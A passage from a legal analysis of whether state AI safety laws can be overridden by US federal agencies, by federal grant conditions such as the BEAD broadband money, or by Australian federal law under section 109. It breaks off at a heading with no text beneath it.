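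The framework is more vulnerable, especially in California. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts there, ruled against two other California disclosure laws. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other required online businesses to assess in writing whether their services could expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court found that both laws probably violated the First Amendment because they required companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that requiring a safety framework does the same, since people disagree sharply about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

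California could reply that the earlier laws concerned what people say and see online, while a framework describes the safety of a product. It could add that the developer chooses its own danger thresholds and does not have to endorse the state's view of the risk. This argument is good for a model that carries out cyberattacks but weaker for one that helps someone build a weapon, because that model helps by producing text. The developer could then say that the state is asking for its opinion on dangerous speech.

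The reporting duty should survive a First Amendment challenge. The framework duty probably would too, but the state would run a substantial risk of losing. Under strict scrutiny, a judge might ask why the state did not regulate dangerous conduct directly, for example by forbidding developers to release a model that fails a safety test. That law would compel less speech, but it would interfere far more with interstate business, which would invite a stronger Commerce Clause claim.

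The other constitutional grounds look weaker. An equal protection claim like the one in Colorado would have little basis, because the test law does not mention race or sex, and a state needs only a rational reason to treat large companies differently from small ones. A developer could claim that publishing a framework destroys its trade secrets, but SB 53 lets companies redact them. It could also argue that "catastrophic risk" is too vague to follow, but California's definition sets specific casualty and dollar thresholds.

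Timing could decide the first requests to block the New York and Illinois safety laws. Both governors signed them months ago, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. A developer that asks for an emergency order in late December would face the same objection xAI faced in Minnesota, that it waited too long. Judge Frank's reasoning does not bind judges in New York or Illinois, and the Eighth Circuit may yet reject it, but a developer that intends to challenge either law has little reason to wait.

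## Whether federal agencies can override state AI laws

An executive order cannot override a state law, but a federal agency's regulation sometimes can. In his December 2025 order, President Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when that law overrides state AI rules. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The FTC has published a proposal, and the FCC has done very little. Neither agency seems to have the power to block the test law.

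### When an agency's act displaces state law

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Its action can override state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject, the agency stayed within that power, and the action has the force of law, meaning it binds people as a statute would.

The Supreme Court wrote in 1986 that a federal agency "literally has no power to act", let alone override state law, until Congress grants it that power. The FCC had told states how to account for the ageing of telephone equipment when they set prices for local calls, and it lost because Congress had left local service to the states. A federal board with broad power over federally chartered savings and loan associations had won a similar dispute in 1982. California limited a lender's right to demand full repayment of a mortgage when the owner sold the house, but the board issued a regulation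 that let these associations demand repayment. The Court held that the regulation displaced California's law.

Agencies usually make binding rules by publishing a draft, considering public comments and issuing a final text. A policy statement only tells the public how an agency reads the law and plans to enforce it. If the FTC sues a company that ignored a policy statement, it still has to prove that the company broke the underlying statute. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an alert from the law firm BCLP, describes a policy statement as normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. The FTC asked for comments on its AI statement, which BCLP found curious, but that does not make it a rule.

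The FCC once tried to enforce a policy statement as if it were law. In 2005 it published principles for an open internet but said it was not adopting rules. Three years later it relied on those principles to issue an order against Comcast, an internet provider that had interfered with file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the FCC had not tied it to any responsibility Congress had given the agency. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the three advocacy groups call this a close precedent for the FTC's proposal.

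The Supreme Court further weakened agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency's reasoning may still persuade them, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency.

*Loper Bright* changes little for policy statements, which rarely received *Chevron* deference anyway. It matters more if an agency bases a binding rule on a doubtful reading of an old statute. Before the 2024 decision, the FCC could have argued that "telecommunications" was vague enough to cover some AI services and that courts should defer to its view. Now it would have to convince judges that the best reading of the term covers those services.

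### The FTC's proposed policy statement

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices. On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the deadline in Trump's order, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement applying this rule to AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which runs as follows:

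1. AI companies have represented, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate outputs that serve the user's purposes. Users therefore reasonably expect this.
2. A company that steers outputs toward an undisclosed aim misleads those users and may violate section 5. The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to slant its answers to factual questions, in order to correct "historical injustices".
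3. A company cannot excuse the deception by showing that it was trying to obey a state law.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with section 5, so federal law displaces it to the extent of the conflict.

The theory covers only deliberate steering. If a model invents a court case because of its technical limits, the FTC does not regard the error itself as deceptive, though a company could still deceive people about how often such errors happen.

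The FTC's main example of a suspect state law is Colorado's AI act, which the agency said appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's "ideological objectives" (FTC, 2026). By the time of that announcement, Colorado had replaced its original act with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new act covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses using the tools must notify the people affected. When someone sues under existing discrimination law, the act divides fault between the developer and the business using the tool. The FTC worries that a developer facing such a lawsuit would alter its model's outputs to protect itself.

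A company can avoid the problem by telling users what its model is designed to do. But a sentence buried in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts, may not be enough. The notice has to change what users expect, so the more surprising the model's design is, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

The FTC published the proposal in the Federal Register on July 7 as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and accepted comments through July 31. It appears not to have issued a final version. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still called it a proposed statement.

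### Authority, deception and free speech

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law and is trying to get around Congress, which has declined to preempt it. The FTC's best reply is that it needs no such authority, because Section 5 is an act of Congress and displaces conflicting state law whether or not the FTC has published anything. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF accept that obeying a state law is no defence to breaking a federal one.

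That reply works only if a court finds a real conflict, and a 1990 federal appeals court ruling counts against the FTC. The year before, the FTC had made a binding rule against state laws that, for example, stopped optometrists from practising inside shops, because it thought those laws hurt consumers. The court struck down the rule, holding that section 5 lets the FTC police businesses, not states acting as lawmakers. The FTC could answer that its AI theory concerns what companies do, but it would still be asking a court to set aside a state law under a statute that does not mention preemption.

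The three groups add that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political importance. They think this doctrine would defeat even a binding FTC rule on the accuracy of AI outputs. The objection is strong against a general accuracy standard but weak against an ordinary lawsuit over a false advertisement.

Critics also say the FTC has not shown that anyone is deceived. EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a company does not mislead them by doing so. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF point out that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data on what users expect. The FTC's own footnotes show that companies make different promises, with xAI advertising Grok as giving "unfiltered answers" and Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

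The FTC could reply that it often infers an implied claim from an advertisement without a survey, and that people who expect a lender to obey the law may not guess that obeying it has made the lender's software less accurate. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, offers some support by calling the integrity of AI systems a consumer protection issue, since people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. These arguments could justify a case against one company that made a specific claim, as when the FTC pursued the seller of an AI-text detector for overstating its accuracy, but they do not establish what every AI company has promised every user.

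The free speech objection is that choosing what a model learns and how it answers is an editorial judgment, much like a newspaper's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not "un-bias" private expression. The FTC would probably answer that it is only targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. The strength of that answer depends on the product. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, notes in its comment that some uses of AI are protected speech and others are not. A credit score is much easier to regulate than a chatbot's account of history, yet the FTC's own example of slanted answers looks more like the chatbot's account. The free speech objection would also threaten a state law that dictated what chatbots say.

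Even a statement with no legal force could make companies hesitate to follow state law, because an FTC investigation is expensive whatever its outcome. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF fear that the FTC would choose its targets for political reasons. They say the FTC took no action against xAI after Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, although they consider Grok's behavior just the kind of steering the statement describes.

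### Obeying both laws by disclosing

The developer in the earlier example makes its loan-scoring model slightly less accurate to avoid discrimination suits in Colorado. Under the FTC's theory, it deceives the banks that buy the model if they still believe they are getting the most accurate prediction available. The developer could put a notice beside every score saying that it has made this adjustment and that accuracy may suffer. The banks would then know what they were buying, and Colorado's law does not forbid the notice.

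The developer can obey both laws, so the FTC could not show that doing so is impossible. Arnold & Porter expects that the FTC might instead call Colorado's law an obstacle to section 5, because the state law pushes developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. This argument seems weak, because Congress wanted to prevent deception and a clear notice does that. The FTC has also left practical questions open, such as whether a general statement that outputs comply with discrimination law would be enough.

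A state law would clearly conflict with section 5 if it made companies alter outputs and stopped them from telling users. The three groups say the FTC has identified no state law that requires deception.

A different federal statute would be a better basis for preempting state laws on hiring tools. Since 1991, federal civil rights law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. A state law that required such adjustments would be preempted no matter how clearly the employer disclosed them.

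### The FCC and the Communications Act

The FCC took up state AI laws before Trump asked it to. In September 2025 its chair, Brendan Carr, said the agency was exploring whether it could override "heavy handed" ones, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). That month, in an inquiry about barriers to building wired networks, the FCC asked about state and local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI". PYMNTS reported that industry groups urged the FCC to use section 253 of the Communications Act. Section 253 bars state rules that prevent a company from providing telecommunications service, and requires the FCC to preempt them.

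In reply, 23 state attorneys general listed laws on matters such as consumer scams and rents set by AI. They argued that none of these laws was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks (quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption Rule*).

After Trump signed his order, Carr said the FCC would open a proceeding on the order's disclosure standard and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. The FCC does not appear to have opened one, and its deadline depends on the Commerce Department's missing review.

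The Communications Act gives the FCC very little authority over AI models. It defines telecommunications as transmitting information of the user's choosing between points the user chooses, without changing its form or content. A chatbot generates new content, so its developer is a customer of the network rather than a carrier. A chatbot looks more like part of the act's "information service" category, which includes generating information and which the FCC has little power to regulate.

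The FCC has authority over some uses of AI. In 2024 it ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. It could probably also use section 253 to preempt a state law that barred telephone companies from using AI to run their networks, if the ban effectively prevented them from offering service. Neither power extends to how a developer tests a frontier model.

In the dispute over net neutrality, courts refused to let the FCC preempt state laws where it lacked the power to regulate. In 2018 the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It also classified broadband as an information service and told states not to adopt rules of their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the repeal but struck down the blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had given up its authority to impose such rules, so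 it could not use that authority to stop states from imposing them. The Ninth Circuit upheld California's net neutrality law in 2022 for much the same reason.

When a later FCC tried to restore the federal rules, the Sixth Circuit relied on *Loper Bright* and decided for itself, in January 2025, that broadband is an information service. If the FCC cannot treat broadband providers, which carry data, as telecommunications providers, it is even less likely to be able to treat AI developers that way.

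A 2018 Eighth Circuit ruling helps the FCC. The court stopped Minnesota from regulating an internet telephone service because it read federal law as a decision to leave information services unregulated. A developer could argue that the same policy covers chatbots. But that case concerned a state applying telephone regulation to a telephone service. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch later doubted that a mere policy of not regulating can preempt state law, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has rejected the argument that it can.

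### The test law under both theories

The FTC's argument fails against the test law at the second step, because a developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents without changing any of its model's answers. Both duties require more disclosure, and section 5 may reinforce them. If a developer published a framework and then ignored it, the FTC could treat the framework as a false promise to customers.

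The FTC might object to a practice the framework describes, such as training a model to refuse questions about making pathogens, which is a kind of steering. But the test law lets the developer choose its own safeguards, users can see a refusal, and the framework discloses the practice. The table compares the test law with Colorado's new act and a hypothetical law that would create a real conflict.

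| State law | Does it require altered outputs? | May the company tell users? | Conflict with section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test law | No | Yes | None |
| Colorado's new act | No, though fear of lawsuits may encourage it | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Invented law: models must give subtly wrong answers about pathogens, and companies must keep this secret | Yes | No | Probable |

The FCC's possible standard is aimed much more directly at the test law, since both concern reporting and disclosure. Suppose the FCC gave developers 30 days to report an incident and barred shorter state deadlines. A developer that missed California's 15-day deadline could cite the federal rule, but the court would probably find that Congress had not given the FCC power over AI developers, and the developer would owe the state penalty.

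Congress could give federal agencies the authority they lack to override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would give that authority to the Department of Commerce and would itself override some state laws. However, Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan proposed on November 19 to let more protective state laws stand.

Even without a new statute, a federal reporting standard could replace California's if the state accepted it under SB 53, but the 30-day rule would be too lenient to qualify.

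## Federal grants as pressure on state law

A federal agency that cannot override a state law may still control money the state wants. A grant condition can require the state to repeal the law, or promise not to enforce it, before it gets the money. If the state turns the grant down, companies must still obey its law. A state that takes the money and then breaks its promise may lose the rest of the grant or have to repay what it has received.

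Federal grants cover roughly a third of state spending, so attaching conditions to them can put strong pressure on states. These conditions also get around the anti-commandeering rule, because a state is free to refuse the money.

### The drinking age and Medicaid cases

In 1984 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5% of federal highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the condition by seven votes to two, without deciding whether Congress could have set a national drinking age directly. It listed four requirements:

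- The spending must serve the general welfare. Courts nearly always accept Congress's judgment about this.
- The condition must be clear, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to.
- The condition must relate to the purpose of the federal program. The drinking age met this test because teenagers were driving to states with lower age limits, drinking there and driving home.
- Nothing else in the Constitution may forbid the condition. Congress could not pay a state to inflict cruel punishments, for example.

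Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that the third requirement should be stricter. She objected that the condition stopped teenagers from drinking even when they had no plans to drive, and that the majority's reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything that affected highways. The Court has not adopted her view, but it has not considered a link as weak as the one between AI safety and broadband cables.

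The Court added in *Dole* that a financial offer could be large enough to become compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget, which the Court did not consider compulsion.

The Court first found a condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes that the states and the federal government fund jointly. The federal government was already spending more than $233 billion a year on the program, and a state that refused the expansion could lose all its federal Medicaid money, not just the new funds. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head" because the threatened loss was over 10% of the average state's total budget. Seven justices found the threat unconstitutional, and the Court let the government withhold only the money for the expansion.

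The Court did not say at what point between half a percent and 10% of a state's budget a threatened loss of funds becomes coercive. The percentage may not be all that matters, because Roberts also objected that Congress was threatening money for an established program to make states join what he considered a new one.

### Why Congress has to authorise the condition

The Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so a president can add a condition to a grant only if a statute allows it. In January 2017 President Trump ordered officials to deny federal grants to "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. San Francisco and Santa Clara County sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for them in 2018 because Congress had not authorised the condition. The order told officials to act only as far as the law allowed, but the court held that this wording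 did not make the order lawful. In 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked an immigration condition on transportation grants for similar reasons.

Trump has taken the same approach to AI. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary grants. Estrada (2025) argues in *Artificial Authority* that penalising states in this way without Congress "raises constitutional red flags". The December executive order went further, with two separate instructions on grants.

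One provision requires the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The other requires all agencies to work out whether they may put conditions on their discretionary grants. To qualify, a state would need either to have no AI law that conflicts with Trump's policy or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while it receives the money.

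The second instruction is easier to defend in principle, because Congress often gives officials some choice over who receives discretionary grants. But the power to choose the best research proposals, for instance, does not obviously include the power to reject every proposal from a state with an AI law.

### The broadband money

Congress created the BEAD broadband program in its 2021 infrastructure act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) puts total funding at $42.45 billion. States receive the money and pass most of it to internet providers, which build connections to homes and businesses that lack good service.

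In 2025 the Trump administration restructured the program to favour the cheapest way of connecting each place. States then planned to spend about $18.2 billion to reach 3.79 million locations, leaving about $21 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The remainder is called "non-deployment" money because states expected to spend it on things other than building networks, such as modernising 911 emergency call systems, which was one suggestion in Congress. Trump's order would deny this money to states with onerous AI laws.

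NTIA was supposed to explain by March 11, 2026, how states could use the remainder and which states were ineligible. It postponed the guidance, saying it needed to review comments and hear from state officials again (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026)). On June 30 the agency's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship", but that she had made "no final decision" about states' AI laws. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI" (both quoted in Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)).

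On September 3 NTIA finally issued a notice that covered only part of the money and did not settle the AI question. States must first run another round of bidding to connect homes and businesses that the main round missed, which could last about nine months if every step takes the full time allowed. One outside estimate put the cost of the new round at between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for other uses. NTIA will address those uses once it has a better idea of the cost. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the rest of the guidance at the end of September.

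As of early December, NTIA appears to have published no rule denying broadband money to states with AI laws, and no state appears to have lost money because of such a law. NTIA has withheld the remaining money from every state, including those without AI laws, so the delay is not a penalty on California or New York.

The threat may still affect what legislators do. Missouri lawmakers feared that an AI bill could cost their state $900 million, according to a headline summary in Broadband Breakfast's *California Broadband*. A similar threat seems to have stopped a California bill on cheap internet plans in 2025. Its sponsor, Tasha Boerner, said NTIA had told her office that regulating prices would disqualify the state. She said she did not want to risk the state's $1.86 billion allocation (Community Networks' *Whodunit Brewing in California*). Because the bill did not become law, NTIA did not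 have to defend its legal position in court.

### California's $1.42 billion grant

The closest real case to an AI grant condition is a dispute over California's internet and telephone rules. In November 2025 NTIA added Condition 50 to its broadband grants. A state that takes the money must stop enforcing certain broadband rules against the internet providers that receive a share of it, and against their affiliates. This applies throughout the state, not just where the grant pays for new connections. NTIA argues that such rules threaten construction and the providers' finances, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026).

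On August 31, 2026, the federal government offered California $1.42 billion to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses to the internet. Dayen (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that if the state accepted the money, it could not enforce its internet rules for 14 years, including any it passed during that time. Most of the money would go to a few large companies, including Comcast, AT&T and SpaceX's Starlink, so the condition would cover much of the state's internet market.

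What California stood to lose included its 2018 net neutrality law and the $20 plans for low-income customers that it had required when it approved two telecom mergers. Public Knowledge, which opposes the condition, estimated that accepting it could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040 (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). That is about eleven times the grant. Even if the true cost were a fifth of the estimate, it would still exceed the grant.

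California tried to take the money without making the promise. In a letter dated November 2, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates telecom companies in the state, accepted the award but reserved the right to challenge its terms. It made three main points:

1. The terms are vague and do not override state law.
2. The commission cannot waive duties that state law imposes on it, or make promises on behalf of other California authorities that enforce the rules.
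3. It will sign contracts with the internet providers only if the two sides resolve their disagreements and the other applicable conditions are met.

California also said it still wanted to enforce its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require some companies to offer telephone service to anyone in their area who asks (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The Trump administration replied within days and gave the state's objections little weight, according to Neenan (2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

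The third point in California's letter could matter most. In May, NTIA told internet providers to report any state contract that left out required language or altered their rights, and warned that such changes put the state's whole award at risk (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026)). If California signed contracts with that language, Comcast could cite its own contract when the state tried to enforce net neutrality. Without a signed contract, a provider would have a harder time relying on a promise that California says it never made. But providers also cannot start building with the money until they have contracts, so waiting hurts the people the program is meant to connect.

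Condition 50 has a better chance in court than a condition about AI would, because rules on internet service are closely related to a program that pays for internet service. Its weak point is whether NTIA has the authority to impose it. The 2021 act does not tell states to suspend net neutrality, and it says that nothing in it authorises NTIA to regulate broadband prices. California could argue that forbidding state price rules is a way of regulating prices. NTIA would answer that it is leaving companies free to set their own. *Experts*, an article from Community Networks, a group that supports public broadband, reports that specialists doubt the agency can legally withhold money over state affordability laws. If California won on this point, a broadband condition about AI would almost certainly fail too.

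### The test law and a grant condition

Suppose NTIA offered California its share of the remaining broadband money only if the state repealed the test law. California's allocation is $1.86 billion and its construction grant is $1.42 billion, so at most about $440 million is left. The new bidding round and other costs may reduce that sum.

The table applies the requirements to this demand and to a hypothetical new program. In that program, Congress would offer states the same amount to build computing centres for AI research, on the express condition that they have no safety law for frontier developers.

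| Requirement | NTIA's broadband money | New AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Congress authorised the condition | Probably not | Yes |
| General welfare | Met | Met |
| Clear notice | Not met at present | Met |
| Related to the program | Doubtful | Probably met |
| No other constitutional bar | Met | Met |
| Not coercive | Met | Met |

To claim authority, NTIA could cite the 2021 act, which lets it approve other uses of the money that it finds necessary for the program's goals. That power covers what states buy, and it would be a stretch to apply it to their AI laws. Before Trump signed his order, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Democrats Demand Trump Administration Follow the Law and Implement BEAD Program* (2025) made the broader objection that an executive order cannot override a statute.

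States also lack clear notice of which laws count as onerous while the Commerce Department's list is missing. Even with a list, states could argue that the condition came too late. NTIA's *Final Guidance for BEAD Funding of Alternative Broadband Technology* records that the agency had committed all $42.45 billion to states and territories before Trump signed the order. NTIA would reply that it committed the money subject to the terms of each award.

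NTIA would need something more specific than a "symbiotic relationship" to show that the condition relates to broadband. Trump's order directs the agency to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that use fast networks. The claim about AI applications is more plausible than the one about construction, but a duty to publish a safety document does not stop anyone from laying cable or using a chatbot.

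Coercion is California's weakest argument. The state's 2025–26 budget was about $321 billion, not counting federal money, so $440 million is about 0.14% of one year's spending. That is well below the share South Dakota stood to lose in *Dole*. The broadband-linked moratorium that the Senate considered in 2025 might have put the whole $1.86 billion at risk, still only about 0.6%. California could argue that Congress was threatening money it had already promised, as in the Medicaid case, but the sum is probably too small for that argument to succeed.

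Even if the condition were lawful, California could refuse it and lose $440 million, about $11 per resident. Missouri's $900 million is roughly $145 per resident, so the same threat is much more serious there. The earlier example used an invented figure of $12 billion for what an AI catastrophe would cost California. At that figure, keeping the test law would be worth $440 million if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 3.7 percentage points over the law's lifetime. That is a large reduction to expect from a disclosure law, and a state with doubts about its law might well prefer the money.

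If the federal government asked only for a promise not to enforce the test law, the promise would have to come from someone with the power to make it. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties, and the Attorney General is elected and does not answer to the state's broadband office. The legislature could settle the matter by suspending the law. Otherwise California could argue, as it did in its November letter, that the agency accepting the grant cannot bind the official who enforces the law.

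## How Australian federal law overrides state law

Australia's federal government has no veto over state laws, so it has to pass a statute to override them. The High Court, the country's highest court, decides whether a federal law and a state law conflict, without the presumption in favour of state law that American courts have often applied. Australia appears to have no general AI act, so there is currently little federal law for a state AI law to conflict with.

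### Section 109

Under section 109 of the constitution, a federal law prevails over an inconsistent state law, and the state law "shall, to the extent of the inconsistency, be invalid" (AustLII, *Commonwealth of Australia Constitution Act*).

The High Court treats a state law that conflicts with a federal law as inoperative for as long as the conflict lasts, so the term "invalid" is misleading. A 1943 Victorian act gave returning soldiers preference for jobs and promotions. In 1948 the Court held that a later federal act had displaced part of it. After the federal provisions ended, the Court held in 1961 that the Victorian ones applied again, although Victoria had not passed them a second time.

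The phrase "to the extent of" usually means that only the inconsistent provisions of a state act are invalid, but sometimes the rest of the act cannot work without them, so the whole act is invalid. Western Australia passed an act in 2015 to take over the assets of the collapsed Bell Group and divide them among its creditors, including the federal tax office. The High Court unanimously held the whole act invalid because it was inconsistent with federal tax law, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Bell Group NV (in liq) v Western Australia* (2016).

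### Tests for inconsistency

The simplest conflict between federal and state law arises when nobody can obey both. A Queensland act once required a local vote on liquor licensing on the same day as a Senate election, while a federal act banned any state vote on that day. The High Court of Australia held in 1920 that the federal law prevailed, and it recounted the case in *Spence v Queensland* (2019).

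Two laws can also clash when a person could obey both. In the High Court of Australia case *Clyde Engineering Company Limited v Cowburn* (1926), John Cowburn's federal award, a binding ruling on pay and conditions, set a 48-hour week. New South Wales had just legislated for a 44-hour week on full pay, including for workers under federal awards. Cowburn worked 44 hours, and his employer deducted nine shillings and fourpence for the other four. The employer could have complied with both laws by paying him his full wage.

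Five of the seven judges held that the laws were inconsistent anyway. Two of them reasoned that a state law is inconsistent with a federal one if it takes away a right the federal law gives, in this case the employers' right under the award to dock pay for missed hours. Justice Isaac Isaacs mocked the idea that the only test was whether someone could obey both laws. He wrote that under that test, if one act punished armed robbery with 25 lashes and a later act with 20, the robber would have to receive 45.

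Isaacs also proposed a broader test, under which a state law fails if it enters a field that federal law was meant to cover completely. The High Court of Australia gave the leading statement of this test in *Ex parte McLean* (1930). James McLean, a shearer, had injured his employer's sheep and left two inches of wool on them. A magistrate fined him £2 under a New South Wales act for neglecting his contract. But a federal award also required him to perform that contract, and federal law set its own penalty for breaking the award.

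The High Court overturned the conviction, although both laws required the same thing of McLean. Justice Owen Dixon wrote that the outcome depended on whether the federal Parliament meant to state "completely, exhaustively, or exclusively" what the law would be. If it meant only to add to state law, both laws could apply. Dixon's test resembles field preemption in the United States. He suggested that ordinary criminal law might still apply to a shearer who wounded a sheep out of malice, because that law has nothing to do with industrial relations.

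Two later criminal cases show how much the outcome depends on the federal statute. In *Dickson v The Queen* (2010), a Victorian court had convicted a man of conspiring to steal cigarettes held by the customs service. Federal conspiracy law required at least one conspirator to have taken a step towards the crime, and Victorian law did not. The High Court held that Victoria could not punish agreements that the federal Parliament had chosen not to criminalise. In *Momcilovic v The Queen* (2011), the maximum sentence for drug trafficking was 15 years under Victorian law and ten under federal law. The Court found no inconsistency, partly because Parliament had stated in the federal criminal code that it did not intend to exclude state drug laws.

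The closest precedent for AI safety may be a 2019 case about a hot-air balloon passenger in the Northern Territory who died after a fan used to inflate the balloon caught her scarf. The territory prosecuted the operator under its workplace safety law, and the operator argued that federal aviation law covered the whole subject of air safety. Most of the judges disagreed, because the federal rules were written on the assumption that other safety laws would also apply. The Victorian Government Solicitor's Office notes that two judges thought federal law generally covered the whole subject, though one of them recognised an exception that applied to the case. A detailed federal safety scheme therefore does not automatically displace a state one, but judges can disagree about how to read the same scheme.

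### The same-sex marriage case

In 2013 the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) legalised same-sex marriage, which federal law did not allow. About 30 couples married before the High Court struck down the territory's law, five days after the first weddings. The court applied section 28 of the ACT's self-government act, a federal statute, because section 109 of the constitution covers only states. Under section 28, a territory law has no effect if it is inconsistent with federal law, but it counts as consistent to the extent that the two can operate at the same time.

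The reasoning in the High Court of Australia's *The Commonwealth v Australian Capital Territory* (2013) is still useful for the states, because the Court used ideas from its section 109 cases. It went through four steps:

1. The constitution lets the federal Parliament make laws about marriage, and "marriage" includes same-sex marriage. If Parliament had lacked power over same-sex marriage, the territory's law would probably have survived.
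2. The federal Marriage Act was meant to be a complete statement of who can marry. In 2004 Parliament had added a definition of marriage as the union of a man and a woman.
3. A complete statement implies a negative. Nothing in the act told territories not to create other kinds of marriage, but the Court read it as providing that no other kind could exist in Australia.
4. The territory's wedding provisions therefore had no effect. Its rules on divorce and the rights of married couples depended on those provisions, so the whole act failed.

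The ACT argued that its law created a different legal status from the federal one. The Court said it had to examine the status's legal content and consequences, whatever the legislature called it. The ACT's version was a lifelong, exclusive union that only a court or a later marriage could end, and the act's title included the words "marriage equality".

The Court said the territory's provisions would be inoperative "so long as" the federal definition of marriage stood. Parliament changed the definition in 2017, but any revival of the territory's act would have had no practical effect, because the act applied only to couples who could not marry under federal law.

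The third step is the main risk to a state AI law. If a federal act required safety frameworks only from companies above a certain size, a court might infer that Parliament meant smaller companies to be free of the duty. In that case, the federal act would override a state law that imposed the duty on them, even if the state called its law consumer protection.

### Federal powers over AI

A federal law can override a state law only if it is itself valid. At least four of the powers the constitution gives Parliament could support an AI act:

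- The corporations power covers foreign companies and Australian trading or financial companies.
- The communications power covers postal, telegraph and telephone services and others like them. It could support rules for AI that people use over the internet.
- The trade power covers trade with other countries and among the states, though not trade within one state.
- The external affairs power lets Parliament carry out treaties. In 1983 it allowed the federal government to stop Tasmania from damming a river in a World Heritage area.

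The corporations power would probably be enough, because frontier developers are companies and most are foreign. The High Court read this power broadly in the *Work Choices* case (2006). Parliament had replaced most state industrial relations laws with a national system that the government expected to cover up to 85% of employees. The states argued that a law made under the power had to concern something distinctive to corporations, which employment is not. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to two. Parliament can regulate a company's activities, its business relationships and the people it employs, so rules on how a company trains a model or reports an accident should be well within the power. An individual who trained a model without forming a company would fall outside it, but might still come under the communications power.

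Under the *Melbourne Corporation* principle, a federal law may not single out the states for special burdens or seriously impair their ability to function as governments. The principle comes from a 1947 case in which the City of Melbourne challenged a 1945 federal law that barred private banks from doing business with states and local councils without the federal Treasurer's consent. The High Court struck down the provision. A federal law that stopped state ministers and judges from using AI, while letting everyone else use it, would probably violate the principle. Displacing a state's rules for private AI companies would not, since every successful use of section 109 takes some policy choice away from a state.

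### Whether Parliament can forbid state laws

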